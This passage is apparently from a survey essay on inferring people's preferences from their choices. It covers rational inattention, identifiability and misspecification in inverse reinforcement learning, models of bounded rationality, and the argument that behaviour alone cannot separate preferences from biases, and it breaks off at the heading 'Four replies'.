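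Both tests treat the utilities as known. When the utilities are unknown, the same inequalities limit their possible values. Suppose a correct "red" is worth 1 and a correct "blue" is worth v to the participant who says "red" on 90 percent of red screens and 60 percent of blue ones. If "red" is her best answer when she gives it, 0.6 must be at least 0.4v, so v is at most 1.5. If "blue" is her best answer when she gives it, 0.8v must be at least 0.2, so v is at least 0.25. Her choices are consistent with any v from 0.25 to 1.5.

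The inequalities also bound the cost of attention. Suppose someone is right 70 percent of the time when a correct answer is worth 1 and 80 percent of the time when it is worth 2. She attended more closely when the extra accuracy gained her 0.2 on average, at the higher stake, but not when it would have gained her 0.1, at the lower one. The extra attention therefore costs her between 0.1 and 0.2.

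*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) builds methods of inverse reinforcement learning on ranges of this kind. Its main example is a radar that adapts its signals to what it detects. An observer flies a drone past the radar in different ways, records its responses, and tests whether it is maximising a utility function and, if so, which one. In the simplest version, the agent chooses within a budget, as in Afriat's theorem. If a utility function fits the data, any increasing transformation of it fits equally well. Krishnamurthy concludes that a single best estimate is not useful, and keeps the whole set of utility functions that satisfy the theorem's inequalities. The observer can use this set to predict future responses and put bounds on the predictions. In the Bayesian version, the agent also chooses what to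 observe, so the observer must infer its information cost as well as its utility.

A range accurately reflects what the data leave open, but it may be too wide to support any conclusion. In the screen example, it doesn't even show whether the participant values a correct "blue" more than a correct "red". The observer has to vary the problem to narrow the range, as the drone does by flying differently.

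### Attention costs from a supply curve

If the observer can test many stakes, the range for the attention cost narrows towards a single curve. Caplin, Csaba and colleagues (2020), in *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics*, recover this curve by comparing a person with a competitive firm. Such a firm produces until the cost of one more unit equals the market price, so an economist who knows how much it supplies at each price can work out its costs and profits without observing them directly. For a person answering questions, the stake corresponds to the price and accuracy to output.

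Let P(c) be her accuracy when a correct answer is worth c more than a wrong one, and suppose that guessing requires no attention. A slightly higher stake raises her net gain in proportion to her accuracy, so the area under the accuracy curve from 0 to c is her expected prize minus the cost of her attention. The cost at stake c is then

K(c) = c P(c) − ∫ P(x) dx

with the integral running from 0 to c. Here is the calculation for a person who is right 50, 65, 75 and 80 percent of the time at stakes of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Joining these points by straight lines gives an area of 0.575 + 0.700 + 0.775, or 2.05. Her expected prize at the highest stake is 2.40, so attention costs her 0.35. She is still better off by 0.55 than if she had guessed. If only the four measured points are available, the inequalities place the cost between 0.2 and 0.5. More stakes would narrow this.

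The method doesn't assume any particular information cost. If accuracy follows the Shannon formula with λ = 1, it returns a cost of 0.111 at a stake of 1, matching the table for the two-state example. Caplin and colleagues implemented the recovery in an experiment. The approach also measures consumers' welfare, the way a supply curve measures profits.

It does assume that the experimenter knows what a correct answer is worth to people. If they also like being right, as the experiment by Liu and colleagues suggested, an observer who counted only the money would wrongly infer that attention takes them little effort. Testing people with no prize is a partial check, because under the theory those who value only the money should then do no better than chance.

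### Tastes from market shares

Shop data contain no experimental stakes, but they may show what different kinds of customer buy. *Social Learning and Selective Attention* (Caplin, Leahy and Matějka, 2015) models buyers who don't know which product suits them. New buyers see past market shares, then learn about their own tastes at a Shannon cost. In the long run, each product's share settles at the weight p(a) that every buyer gives it. Buyers are therefore more likely to choose a product if it is popular, even when it doesn't suit them.

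In one example, a buyer's odds of choosing a product double if it is the best one for her, so she values it 0.69λ more than the rest. The remaining 60 percent of people prefer products less popular than any of the five in the table.

| Product | People it suits best | Market share | How often those people buy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 47% | 64% |
| 2 | 9% | 32% | 49% |
| 3 | 8% | 18% | 30% |
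| 4 | 7% | 3% | 6% |
| 5 | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The most popular product is only slightly more likely to suit a buyer than the fourth most popular, but it sells sixteen times as much. Two thirds of buyers never find the product they would like best.

The people whom product 4 suits best still buy product 1 eight times as often. The ordinary logit rule would imply that they value product 1 more, by 2.08λ. Caplin and colleagues correct this by comparing each group with the market as a whole. If M(i|t) is product i's share among buyers of type t and M(i) is its overall share, then

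[U(i,t) − U(j,t)]/λ = ln { [M(i|t)/M(j|t)] / [M(i)/M(j)] }

For this group, the odds of product 4 over product 1 are 1 to 8, compared with 1 to 16 in the whole market. The group's odds are twice the market's, and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, which is the true advantage of product 4. The observer can calculate this without knowing what buyers believe or how many there are of each type. A company with detailed sales records could in principle know a customer's tastes better than she does.

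A regression based on the same formula relates the corrected shares to product features and prices. All its coefficients contain 1/λ, so if a comparison website halves λ, the cost of learning, every taste will appear to double in strength, a problem Caplin and colleagues warn about. Dividing a feature's coefficient by the price coefficient removes λ, so the estimate of what buyers would pay for the feature stays the same. A follow-up paper, *Rational Inattention and Inference from Market Share Data* (Caplin, Leahy and Matějka, 2016), gives formulas that separate what buyers find out for themselves from what they learn from others, which allow researchers to correct biases while keeping standard logit techniques.

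The correction relies on strong assumptions, including a stable market and the Shannon cost, which laboratory experiments reject. The researcher also has to sort buyers by taste, but the records may contain only age, income and address. The correction can't be applied to a product that nobody buys, even if many people would like it, because the product has no shares to correct.

Political scientists face a similar problem when they ask what badly informed voters would want if they knew more. They look at how informed voters of the same age, sex and education vote, and attribute those preferences to the badly informed voters. The reasoning of Caplin and colleagues implies that this is right only if the informed voters are fully informed, because otherwise their votes also lean towards the popular choice.

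### Goods that look like complements

Economists call two goods complements if making one more attractive raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. Csaba (2018), in *Attentional Complements*, shows that scarce attention can produce this pattern between goods that people use as substitutes. Suppose a traveller choosing between a bus, a train and a flight doesn't know whether the bus will get stuck in traffic or whether there is a cheap flight. If the city opens a bus lane, she no longer has to check the traffic and can use that time to look at air fares. She then finds cheap flights more often, so improving the bus leads her to fly more.

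The same thing can happen under the ordinary Shannon cost. In the earlier example, adding a third action made the agent choose action 1 more often. If the third action is instead available from the start but initially yields nothing in state 1, the agent still ignores the state. Raising that payoff to 3 then has the same effect as adding the action did. Random-utility models rule out this effect too.

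Csaba notes that a random-utility model may still fit past choices about as well as one that includes attention. A transport company that relied on the random-utility model might expect a bus lane to take passengers from the airlines.

To estimate attention from ordinary choice data, Csaba assumes that the researcher and the travellers start with the same information. Personal characteristics affect how likely a traveller is to have each type of taste, while the features of the options determine what each option is worth to each type, so variation in both separates beliefs from utility. Csaba applied the method to a standard data set on travel choices and found that models without attention underestimate how strongly demand responds to changes. The assumption of shared information is easy to doubt, since travellers often know things about themselves that no survey records.

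An experiment provides more direct support. Participants recruited online chose between risky options and could reduce the uncertainty by counting geometric shapes, which took time they could have spent earning money on other tasks. They changed what they focused on when the payoffs or the cost of information changed. Their choices passed the tests for costly attention once Csaba allowed for differences between people.

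### Rewards in sequential behaviour

Choices over time add a confound of their own, since an action may be attractive for what it brings now or for where it leads. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly how much this leaves open in the maximum-causal-entropy model. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and choose a value v(s) for each state in any way at all. The reward function

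r(s,a) = (1/β) ln p(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s')

then makes that policy optimal and gives each state the chosen value. To see that it works, move the last term to the left. The left side becomes Q(s,a), and the equation becomes the logit policy with v as the value function. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) numbers. This leaves n unknowns, one for each state.

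Suppose a customer with β = 1 and γ = 0.9 chooses the new health plan 73 percent of the time, whichever plan she holds. Perhaps the insurer gives her a gift worth 1 to her each time she signs up for it. Or perhaps she doesn't care about gifts but values being covered by the new plan the following year at 1.11, which is also worth 1 when she chooses, after discounting by 0.9. We could not distinguish these motives by observing her choices under the same conditions, however many years we watched, but we could if the conditions changed.

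| Situation | Chooses the new plan for the gift | Chooses the new plan for the cover |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 73% | 73% |
| γ = 0.5 | 73% | 64% |
| γ = 0.9, and half of the applications for the new plan fail | 73% | 62% |
| Last year before the marketplace closes | 73% | 50% |

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if they differ enough in their discount factors or in how actions lead to new states. They call such a pair value-distinguishing, meaning that no two sets of state values, other than constant ones, could have the same effect on the inferred rewards in both environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds conditions for two and three agents, including two agents in the same environment who differ only in how they discount the future.

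A known end date can replace a second environment, as in the last row. Even if people's reward is the same every year, their behavior will change as the end approaches, and these changes help separate present rewards from future ones. Cao and colleagues show that the reward is then identifiable up to a constant if the observer knows what the final state is worth, the agent can reach every state, and its actions differ enough in how long they keep the agent in each state. In the health-plan example, two years would be enough.

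These results assume the observer knows the choice probabilities exactly. When the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the inferred reward. If the second customer in the table had γ = 0.85 instead of 0.5, she would choose the new plan 73 percent of the time if she wanted the gift and 72 percent of the time if she wanted the cover. The observer would need thousands of choices to tell which she wanted.

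The observer also has to know both discount factors and be sure that the two customers want the same thing, but a customer who cares less about next year may differ from her neighbour in other ways too. Cao and colleagues also assume that the observer knows β, which sets how random the agent's choices are for a given difference in reward. This assumption lets them fix the scale of the rewards. They note that for perfect maximisers, earlier work could determine rewards from several environments only up to a shift and a change of scale.

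## When the model of the person is wrong

A second environment or a known end date helps only if the observer's model of the person is roughly right, and the usual model cannot fit some behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) mentions someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. Under the logit rule with a uniform default and a positive β, a person is always more likely to choose the better of two options. If this smoker would rather not smoke but accepts eight of every ten cigarettes she is offered, no positive β fits her choices. The closest non-negative value is zero, which predicts that she accepts five of every ten.

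An observer who is also estimating her utilities can fit the record more easily by concluding that she likes smoking. Suppose the observer takes β to be 1 and considers two hypotheses, that a cigarette is worth 1 more to her than refusing it and that it is worth 1 less. Each cigarette she accepts multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by e, and each refusal divides them by e. After ten offers and eight cigarettes, the odds are e⁶, or 403 to 1, in favour of the wrong hypothesis, and more data like this will raise them further.

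A default that puts a probability of 0.92 on smoking would reproduce her choices with the right utilities. But that default would have to stay the same in every situation, and temptation grows when the cigarette is within reach. Mistakes that come from a false belief also vary, since they stop when the person learns the truth.

### False beliefs and temptation

Evans and colleagues include such causes in their model of the person. Their agents walk around a grid to find a place to eat, and may have false beliefs about which restaurants are open. Some also discount hyperbolically, multiplying the utility of an outcome d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means stronger discounting. A person with k = 1 per day prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her now. But if both payments are 30 days further away, she prefers to wait for the larger one, because $110 in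 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days only $3.23. She changes her mind on day 30, when the choice is again between $100 that day and $110 the next.

To see what this does to a walk, suppose a doughnut gives an agent 6 on arrival and −4 one step later, while a vegetarian café gives 1 on arrival and 5 one step later. The doughnut shop is three steps from the start. The café is five steps away on a route past the doughnut shop, or six steps away by a detour. With k = 1, the discounted values are:

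| Plan | Value at the start | Value at the door of the doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|
| Eat a doughnut | 0.70 | 4.00 |
| Take the short route to the café | 0.88 | 1.58 |
| Take the detour to the café | 0.77 | – |

Evans and colleagues call an agent naive if she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. She sets off for the café by the short route and ends up eating a doughnut. A sophisticated agent foresees the change and takes the detour. Before discounting, both agents value the café at 6 and the doughnut at 2.

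An observer who sees only the walk has to infer the preference and the bias together. Evans and colleagues describe an agent by her utilities, her beliefs about the restaurants, her type (consistent, naive or sophisticated), her discount rate k and the β of a logit rule. The logit rule adds random errors to the systematic ones. They then use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each combination of these given the walk.

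The inference about each unknown depends on the others. If an agent walks towards the café and turns into the doughnut shop, either her β is very low or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, since she headed that way, but not by enough to resist the doughnut. Her detour also passes a closed noodle shop, so she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. The more firmly she believed it was open, the stronger the evidence that she likes noodles. If she knew it was closed, the walk is no evidence of how much she likes them.

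In a third example, an agent eats doughnuts twice and once takes a detour to the café. The model, which allows for time inconsistency, gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. An observer who didn't allow for it would infer that she prefers doughnuts and attribute the detour to chance.

The agents are fictional, so there is no record of their true preferences, and Evans and colleagues used people's judgments as the standard. In the first experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the agent liked the café rated four explanations of the walk. They rated temptation highest for the naive walk and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated one. In the second, 71 people explained one of the walks in their own words without that evidence. The people and the model agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation, and both favoured false beliefs and plain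 preferences over temptation. In the third, 54 percent of 50 people thought the agent with two doughnuts and one detour preferred the café.

The 54 percent is weak evidence of agreement. Evans and colleagues give a margin of error of 7 points, though the usual 95 percent margin for 50 yes-or-no answers is about 14, and an even split falls within either margin. The figure is also a share of people, while the model's 59 percent is a degree of confidence. The first two experiments are more convincing, because they show that people readily explain a choice by a specific weakness instead of by random error. The experiments could not test whether these explanations are right.

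### How far an error spreads

No model of a person will include every weakness, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong inferred preference or a very wrong one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that either can happen. They measured the error in the model by the KL divergence of the person's real choice probabilities from the assumed ones, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

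The negative result applies to any problem with a continuous range of actions. For any assumed model, any data set and any positive limit on divergence from the model, however small, there is a possible person for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible one. This person's behaviour stays within the limit in every state and for every reward. Each recorded action is also the one this person is most likely to take, so the data are not a record of unusual choices.

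In an example adapted from theirs, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ determines whether she likes low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1), and the observer assumes the logit rule. She picks a number just below 1, so the observer infers that θ is near 1. But suppose her number lies in an interval a trillionth wide, and people with θ near 0 are a billion times more likely to pick from that interval than the logit rule predicts. The correct inference is then that θ is near 0. This quirk changes their behaviour by only about 0.01 nats, because they pick from the interval only about six times in ten thousand.

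That last figure is also why Hong and colleagues don't expect such cases in practice. The theorem's quirk lies exactly where the data are, and a person with such a quirk would hardly ever produce those data.

Their positive result rules such quirks out with two assumptions. Exactly one set of reward parameters must fit the data best under the correct model. And the logarithm of each action's probability must be strongly concave in those parameters, under both the real and the assumed model, which means that it curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some positive constant c. Then, on average over data sets,

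squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where the divergence is averaged over the states that the person visits, at the true reward.

With plenty of data, a person's own choice probabilities fit her choices best on average, and the assumed model with the true reward fits worse by exactly the KL divergence. The best-fitting reward therefore fits better than the true one by at most the divergence. Because of the concavity, if the true reward is at distance d from the best-fitting one, it fits worse by at least cd²/2. This gives the bound that d² is at most 2/c times the divergence.

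Suppose the new health plan is worth 1 more to the woman than the old one and β is 1. She also dislikes paperwork, which the observer leaves out of the model, so she chooses as if the advantage were 0.5. She takes the new plan 62 percent of the time instead of 73, a divergence of 0.028 nats. If the observer knows that the advantage lies between −2 and 2, c is 0.105 and the theorem limits the error to 0.73, compared with an actual error of 0.5. If the advantage could lie between −5 and 5, the limit would be 2.9, because the log-probabilities curve very little as the advantage changes when one option is almost certain.

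Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself for two biases: a false belief about how actions change the world, and myopia, which they model as a discount factor that is too low. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the bias, but the constants are very large. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 167 nats, although no policy with five actions can diverge from a uniform choice by more than 1.6 nats. The bounds show that the error goes to zero as the bias does, but they don't show that the error is small for a bias of any realistic size.

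Concavity can also fail in ordinary problems. Roughly, it requires that once an action loses its appeal as a reward rises, it doesn't regain it as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues give a nine-square grid in which going up from the centre is best if a reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They warn that someone who relied on the bound where its conditions don't hold could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

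Their experiments support the positive result. In three grid worlds, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or discounted the future too heavily, and in the video game Lunar Lander they misjudged the strength of the engines or were still learning to fly. The error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the divergence. Hong and colleagues then trained a policy to imitate ten real players, who tended to crash because they didn't allow for gravity. They moved the observer's model step by step from a near-optimal player towards this policy, and the inferred reward became more accurate. In all of these experiments, however, the observer had to infer only a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. An unknown reward with hundreds of components leaves much more room for error.

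### Which deviations the Boltzmann model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when an observer with the wrong model of a person can still infer the person's reward accurately enough. They assume that the observer has unlimited data, knows the discount factor and the effects of actions, and believes that the person follows the logit rule applied to Bellman's original Q. The observer succeeds by a lenient standard if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, and by a strict standard if it ranks all policies in the same order.

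If a person takes every action at least occasionally, the observer meets the lenient standard if and only if the actions the person takes most often in each state are the optimal ones. Under the same condition, the observer meets the strict standard if and only if the person follows the logit rule, though β may differ from the assumed value.

Suppose the man in the canteen, who values salad, soup and pie at 2, 1 and 0, picks the salad 50 percent of the time, the pie 30 percent and the soup 20 percent, because the pie is nearer the till. At β = 1 the observer infers that he values the salad 0.92 more than the soup, and the pie 0.41 more than the soup. A canteen that relies on these estimates will rightly serve him salad, but if the salad runs out, it will give him pie when he would rather have soup. If he picked the pie most often, the observer would fail by both standards, as it does with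 the smoker.

The other common models leave less room for error, and perfect maximisation leaves none. An observer who assumes the maximum-causal-entropy model can be wrong about the weight on entropy, but if the whole ranking of policies matters, they can't be wrong about anything else.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about the effects of actions. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that this remains true when the observer needs only an approximately correct reward. They use a distance between reward functions that is 0 if the two rank all policies alike, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0.5 for almost all other pairs. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, and actions affect what happens next, the observer can't guarantee that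 the distance between the inferred reward and the true one is below 0.5.

A tiny error can do this. For example, a customer is offered a deal that lowers her utility by 89.5 units this year and raises it by 100 next year. With her discount factor of 0.9, the deal is worth 90 − 89.5, or 0.5, so at β = 1 she accepts it 62 percent of the time. An observer who knows next year's gain but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 infers from that rate that the deal lowers her utility by 90.5 this year, since 91 − 90.5 is also 0.5. An adviser who combined that figure with her real discount factor would value the deal at −0.5 and talk her out of it.

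The mistake is large because big rewards now and later almost cancel. If next year's benefit were 1 instead of 100, the same error in the discount factor would shift the inferred cost by 0.01. Hong and colleagues limit the size of the rewards, but Skalse and Abate don't, which is one reason their conclusions about discounting seem contradictory.

Skalse and Abate also disagree with Hong and colleagues about what counts as a large error. If one option is worth 0.01 more than another, a person with β = 1 chooses it 50.25 percent of the time. If it is worth 0.01 less, they choose it 49.75 percent of the time. An observer who confuses the two cases makes a tiny error in the parameters but reverses the ranking. Skalse and Abate use pairs like this to prove that, for any model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can reverse the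 whole inferred ranking. They criticise Hong and colleagues for using a distance that ignores such reversals, for assuming a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and for leaving it unclear when strong concavity holds.

The first criticism is less damaging than it looks, because a person who is almost indifferent loses almost nothing when an assistant gets her ranking backwards. The distance used by Hong and colleagues reflects this. The criticism of uniqueness is harder to answer, because different rewards can explain the same sequential behaviour exactly. Skalse and Abate's guarantees are for the worst case, so a single contrived pair of rewards is enough to make them fail. They suggest that restricting the possible rewards, for instance to simple ones, could exclude such pairs, provided that it doesn't also exclude the true reward. They leave open whether their result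 on discount factors extends to hyperbolic discounting, the bias that Evans and colleagues studied.

### Replacing the uniform logit rule

Researchers have proposed several more realistic models of the person. The one closest to the information-theoretic models corrects the uniform default for options that resemble each other. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, observe that a robot watching someone move has to consider a continuum of trajectories, many of them nearly identical. As in the problem of the red and blue buses, the logit rule then favours whichever kind of trajectory has the most variants. Their model, LESS, divides the weight of each trajectory by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

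P(trajectory) ∝ exp(reward) / (total similarity to all trajectories)

This is the free-energy solution with β = 1 and a default that is low where trajectories are crowded. LESS therefore keeps the information cost and changes only the default. The modeller must choose which features determine similarity and how close two trajectories must be to count as similar, though Bobu and colleagues estimate that distance from a sample of trajectories.

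Bobu and colleagues tested the logit rule against LESS in an online experiment. In a control group of 40 people, 47.5 percent chose a route to the left of an obstacle over an equally long one to the right. Another 37 people saw two more routes on the right. The logit rule predicts that the share going left should fall to 23 percent, while LESS predicts no change. The observed share was 41 percent, which differs significantly from the first prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the second (p = 0.4). The test treats the 47.5 percent as exact, despite the small control group. Allowing for chance in both groups, the gap between 41 and 23 percent is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. In simulations with a known true reward, LESS also led to more accurate inferences than the logit rule.

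LESS still treats each error as independent of the last. Laidlaw and Dragan, in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), apply the exponential weighting to whole policies, so that a person who errs in one way today will probably err in the same way tomorrow. In a minimal version, a cook can carry each plate through a better or a worse door. Let q be the probability that she takes the better one, and give each policy q a prior weight proportional to exp(q). Before seeing her, the observer expects her to use the worse door 42 percent of the time. After seeing her use it ten times in a row, the observer expects 91 percent, whereas a model with independent errors would still predict 42 percent. The observer has to know which door is worse, since otherwise ten trips through it would look like a preference. The method is therefore better suited to predicting and helping people whose goal is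 known than to finding out what they want.

Other models derive the errors from the way a person plans. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2020) assumes that people search a little way ahead, carry out part of the plan and then search again. Someone who plans this way may use her only key on the nearest door and discover too late that she needed it for the door to her goal. A perfect planner would have saved the key, so an observer who assumes perfect planning with a few slips tends to rule out her real goal, while one who assumes a short search can still consider it.

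*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) treats the amount of planning as an unknown that the observer infers along with the goal. This budget is the number of steps a planning algorithm runs before the person acts. Suppose a walker can reach a prize worth 1 in two steps or a prize worth 3 in six, but plans only four steps ahead. She always takes the small prize, and an observer using the logit rule concludes that she prefers it. An observer whose model includes a budget can also consider that she may not have found the large prize. The observer can tell which explanation is right by moving the large prize to within four steps and seeing which prize she takes.

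| Model | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | Predicting which of four routes people take | Logit rule with a uniform default | Off by 6 percentage points instead of 18 |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | Predicting and assisting players of a cooperative cooking game | Models trained to imitate people | About as good, with far less human data |
| Limited search | Inferring goals from plans that succeed or fail | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | More accurate |
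| Latent budget | Inferring goals from routes and meanings from utterances, and predicting chess moves | Logit rule | As good or better on all three tasks |

The rows aren't comparable because each model was tested on a different task against a different baseline. Only the third row and the first two tasks in the last row involve inferring what an agent is trying to achieve.

### Information costs or process models

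The main argument for information costs is that they require few decisions from the modeller. The logit rule adds only one parameter to the unknown rewards, and an observer who gets that parameter wrong can still rank policies correctly. The solution has a simple formula and doesn't commit the modeller to any particular account of how the person thinks. The method also scales to large datasets. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 study based on Google Maps as the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of. The study fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the recommended routes were 16 to 24 percent better by its measure of route quality.

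This kind of success doesn't show that the inferred rewards are the drivers' real preferences. Skalse and Abate distinguish between using inverse reinforcement learning to reproduce good behaviour and using it to find out what someone wants. A wrong model of the person matters much less for the first purpose. If drivers avoid a fast road because they wrongly believe it is congested, a reward function that penalises the road will predict their routes, but it will still penalise the road after they learn the truth.

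Models of the decision process can represent systematic errors, such as giving in to whatever is nearest or stopping the search too early, and can predict how those errors change with the situation. Estimating β separately for each kind of feedback can't do this. Neither can replacing the Shannon cost with one that fits laboratory behaviour better, as long as the better option is still the more probable one.

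However, the modeller has to choose which weaknesses to include. If the list omits the real one, the observer may attribute its effects to another weakness or to a preference. If the list is long, many combinations will fit the same walk, as in the example of the closed noodle shop. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and others tried in 2019 to learn the biases from behaviour on similar tasks instead, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

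A modeller can combine the approaches. The agents in the doughnut example calculate biased values and then use the logit rule to choose actions based on them, so the biased calculation determines the direction of the errors and β determines how much random error is added. An observer can therefore model the one or two weaknesses that matter most for a task and use β to account for the rest. This works if the remaining errors are close to random, which the observer can check by testing whether they still tend in one direction.

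The most recent work hasn't settled which approach recovers preferences better. Rawat and Rust's survey, published in August 2026, still presents dynamic discrete choice and inverse reinforcement learning as methods that assume people maximise an expected reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, also in 2026, add a complication for process models. They point out that earlier attempts to learn a person's particular errors, including those of Evans and colleagues and of Laidlaw and Dragan, assume that the person's policy stays fixed while the observer watches. That assumption may not hold, because someone who has walked to the closed noodle shop once will probably not make that mistake again.

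## Whether behaviour can reveal preferences without assumptions about rationality

Every method discussed so far assumes something about how a person's preferences lead to actions, such as a logit rule, a false belief or a search that stops early. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that without such assumptions, no amount of behaviour is enough for an observer to work out a person's preferences and way of choosing together, even if the observer prefers simple explanations.

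### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skills, biases and limits. In the free-energy model it would consist of β and the default. Applying the planner to the reward gives a policy π, which determines what the person does in every situation:

π = p(R)

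Their argument has four premises:

1. Behaviour is the output of a planner applied to a reward.
2. Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same behaviour. For any reward at all, some planner turns it into the observed policy.
3. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. The pair that people would judge reasonable is more complex than these.

If all four hold, an observer who looks for the simplest fitting pair will end up with an absurd one. Mindermann and Armstrong give the observer the best possible chance by assuming that the observer already knows the whole policy. Watching the person in a second environment can separate present rewards from future ones, but it need not help here, because the planner may work differently in each environment.

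They give three absurd pairs, shown here for the woman who renews her health plan every year.

| Pair | Reward | Planner | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | She wants to renew each time, and does |
| Anti-rational | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | She wants to do anything but renew, and always does the opposite of what she wants |
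| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Produces the same policy whatever the reward | She wants nothing, and renews anyway |

No record of her choices could refute any of these pairs.

Someone who acts on the wrong pair can do a lot of harm. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and others which implies that, whatever a helper does, its loss will be at least half the maximum possible under some possible reward function. Suppose a canteen must serve a man either salad or pie, each worth between −1 and 1 to him. If it always serves salad, it loses 2 compared with serving pie when pie is worth 1 to him and salad −1. Choosing by coin toss limits the expected loss to 1, half the maximum, and no other policy has a better worst case.

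### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A program can take the simplest pair that fits the behaviour and run its planner on its reward to obtain the policy. A few more lines can then define a reward of 1 for following the policy and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The fully rational pair is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest one, and a similar construction works for the other two. A short instruction can also reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward in any pair, so every sensible explanation has a counterpart of almost the same length in which the person wants the opposite.

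These results depend on the programming language. In a contrived language, the reasonable pair could have the shortest program, so the proofs apply only to languages in which the steps above are short.

The premise that the reasonable pair is more complex is a conjecture, which Mindermann and Armstrong support by pointing out how much such a pair has to specify. In one anchoring experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to give the size of this effect for each kind of good and each person. People also disagree about what is rational. They gave researchers different answers about the Allais paradox, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A division into wants and biases therefore contains information about whoever made it that is not in the behaviour.

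This shows that the reasonable pair is complex, but a human policy is complex too. The shortest program for the policy might use something like real wants and real biases, since these may produce the behaviour. In that case the absurd pairs, which contain the whole policy plus a few extra lines, would be slightly longer than the reasonable one. Even a slight difference can matter, because if an observer's prior halves the probability for each extra bit, ten extra bits make a pair 1,024 times less probable.

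The twin with opposite signs is harder to dismiss, because an engineer can write the same program to maximise a reward or to minimise a cost, and neither version has to be longer. The difference doesn't matter for predicting behaviour. But a helper acts on the reward alone, so the helper has to know whether a high number is good or bad for the person.

### The same pairs in the free-energy model

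None of the works discussed so far makes the connection, but a short derivation shows that the free-energy model contains counterparts of all three absurd pairs. Suppose the observed probabilities p(x) are all positive. Choose any utilities U and any β, and let the default be

p0(x) = p(x) exp(−βU(x)) / K

where K makes the default add up to 1. Multiplying this default by exp(βU(x)) and rescaling gives back p(x). For every utility function, then, some default reproduces the choices exactly. Three special cases correspond to the absurd pairs:

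- **Fully rational.** With a uniform default and a positive β, the utilities U(x) = (1/β) ln p(x) fit the choices. Whatever the person does more often, she wants more. The match is loose, because an agent with a finite β still makes mistakes.
- **Anti-rational.** Replacing (β, U) with (−β, −U) leaves the product βU unchanged, so every probability stays the same under any default.
- **Indifferent.** If β = 0 and the default equals the observed behaviour, utility has no effect on the choices, so any utility function fits.

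In the earlier example with three options, the agent chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.209, 0.253 and 0.538. Each row of the next table predicts exactly these probabilities.

| Explanation | β | Default | Utilities of A, B, C | Best option for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 1, 0.5, 0 | A |
| Fully rational | 1 | Uniform | −0.95, −0.75, 0 | C |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | −1, −0.5, 0 | C |
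| Indifferent | 0 | 0.209, 0.253, 0.538 | Any | Unknown |

An experimenter can exclude two of these rivals by doubling the stakes, if the default stays fixed. The log odds of A over C would rise from −0.95 to 0.05 in the original example, fall to −1.90 for the agent with the uniform default, and stay at −0.95 for the indifferent agent. But the anti-rational agent's log odds would also rise to 0.05, and no change in the stakes would distinguish it from the original agent. The experimenter can rank the options without knowing the size of β, but assuming the wrong sign would reverse the ranking.

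Laboratory researchers who pay for correct answers avoid this problem by assuming that participants prefer more money to less. This assumption is safe, but it comes from what the researchers already know about people, and they would need it no matter how many choices they recorded.

### Four replies

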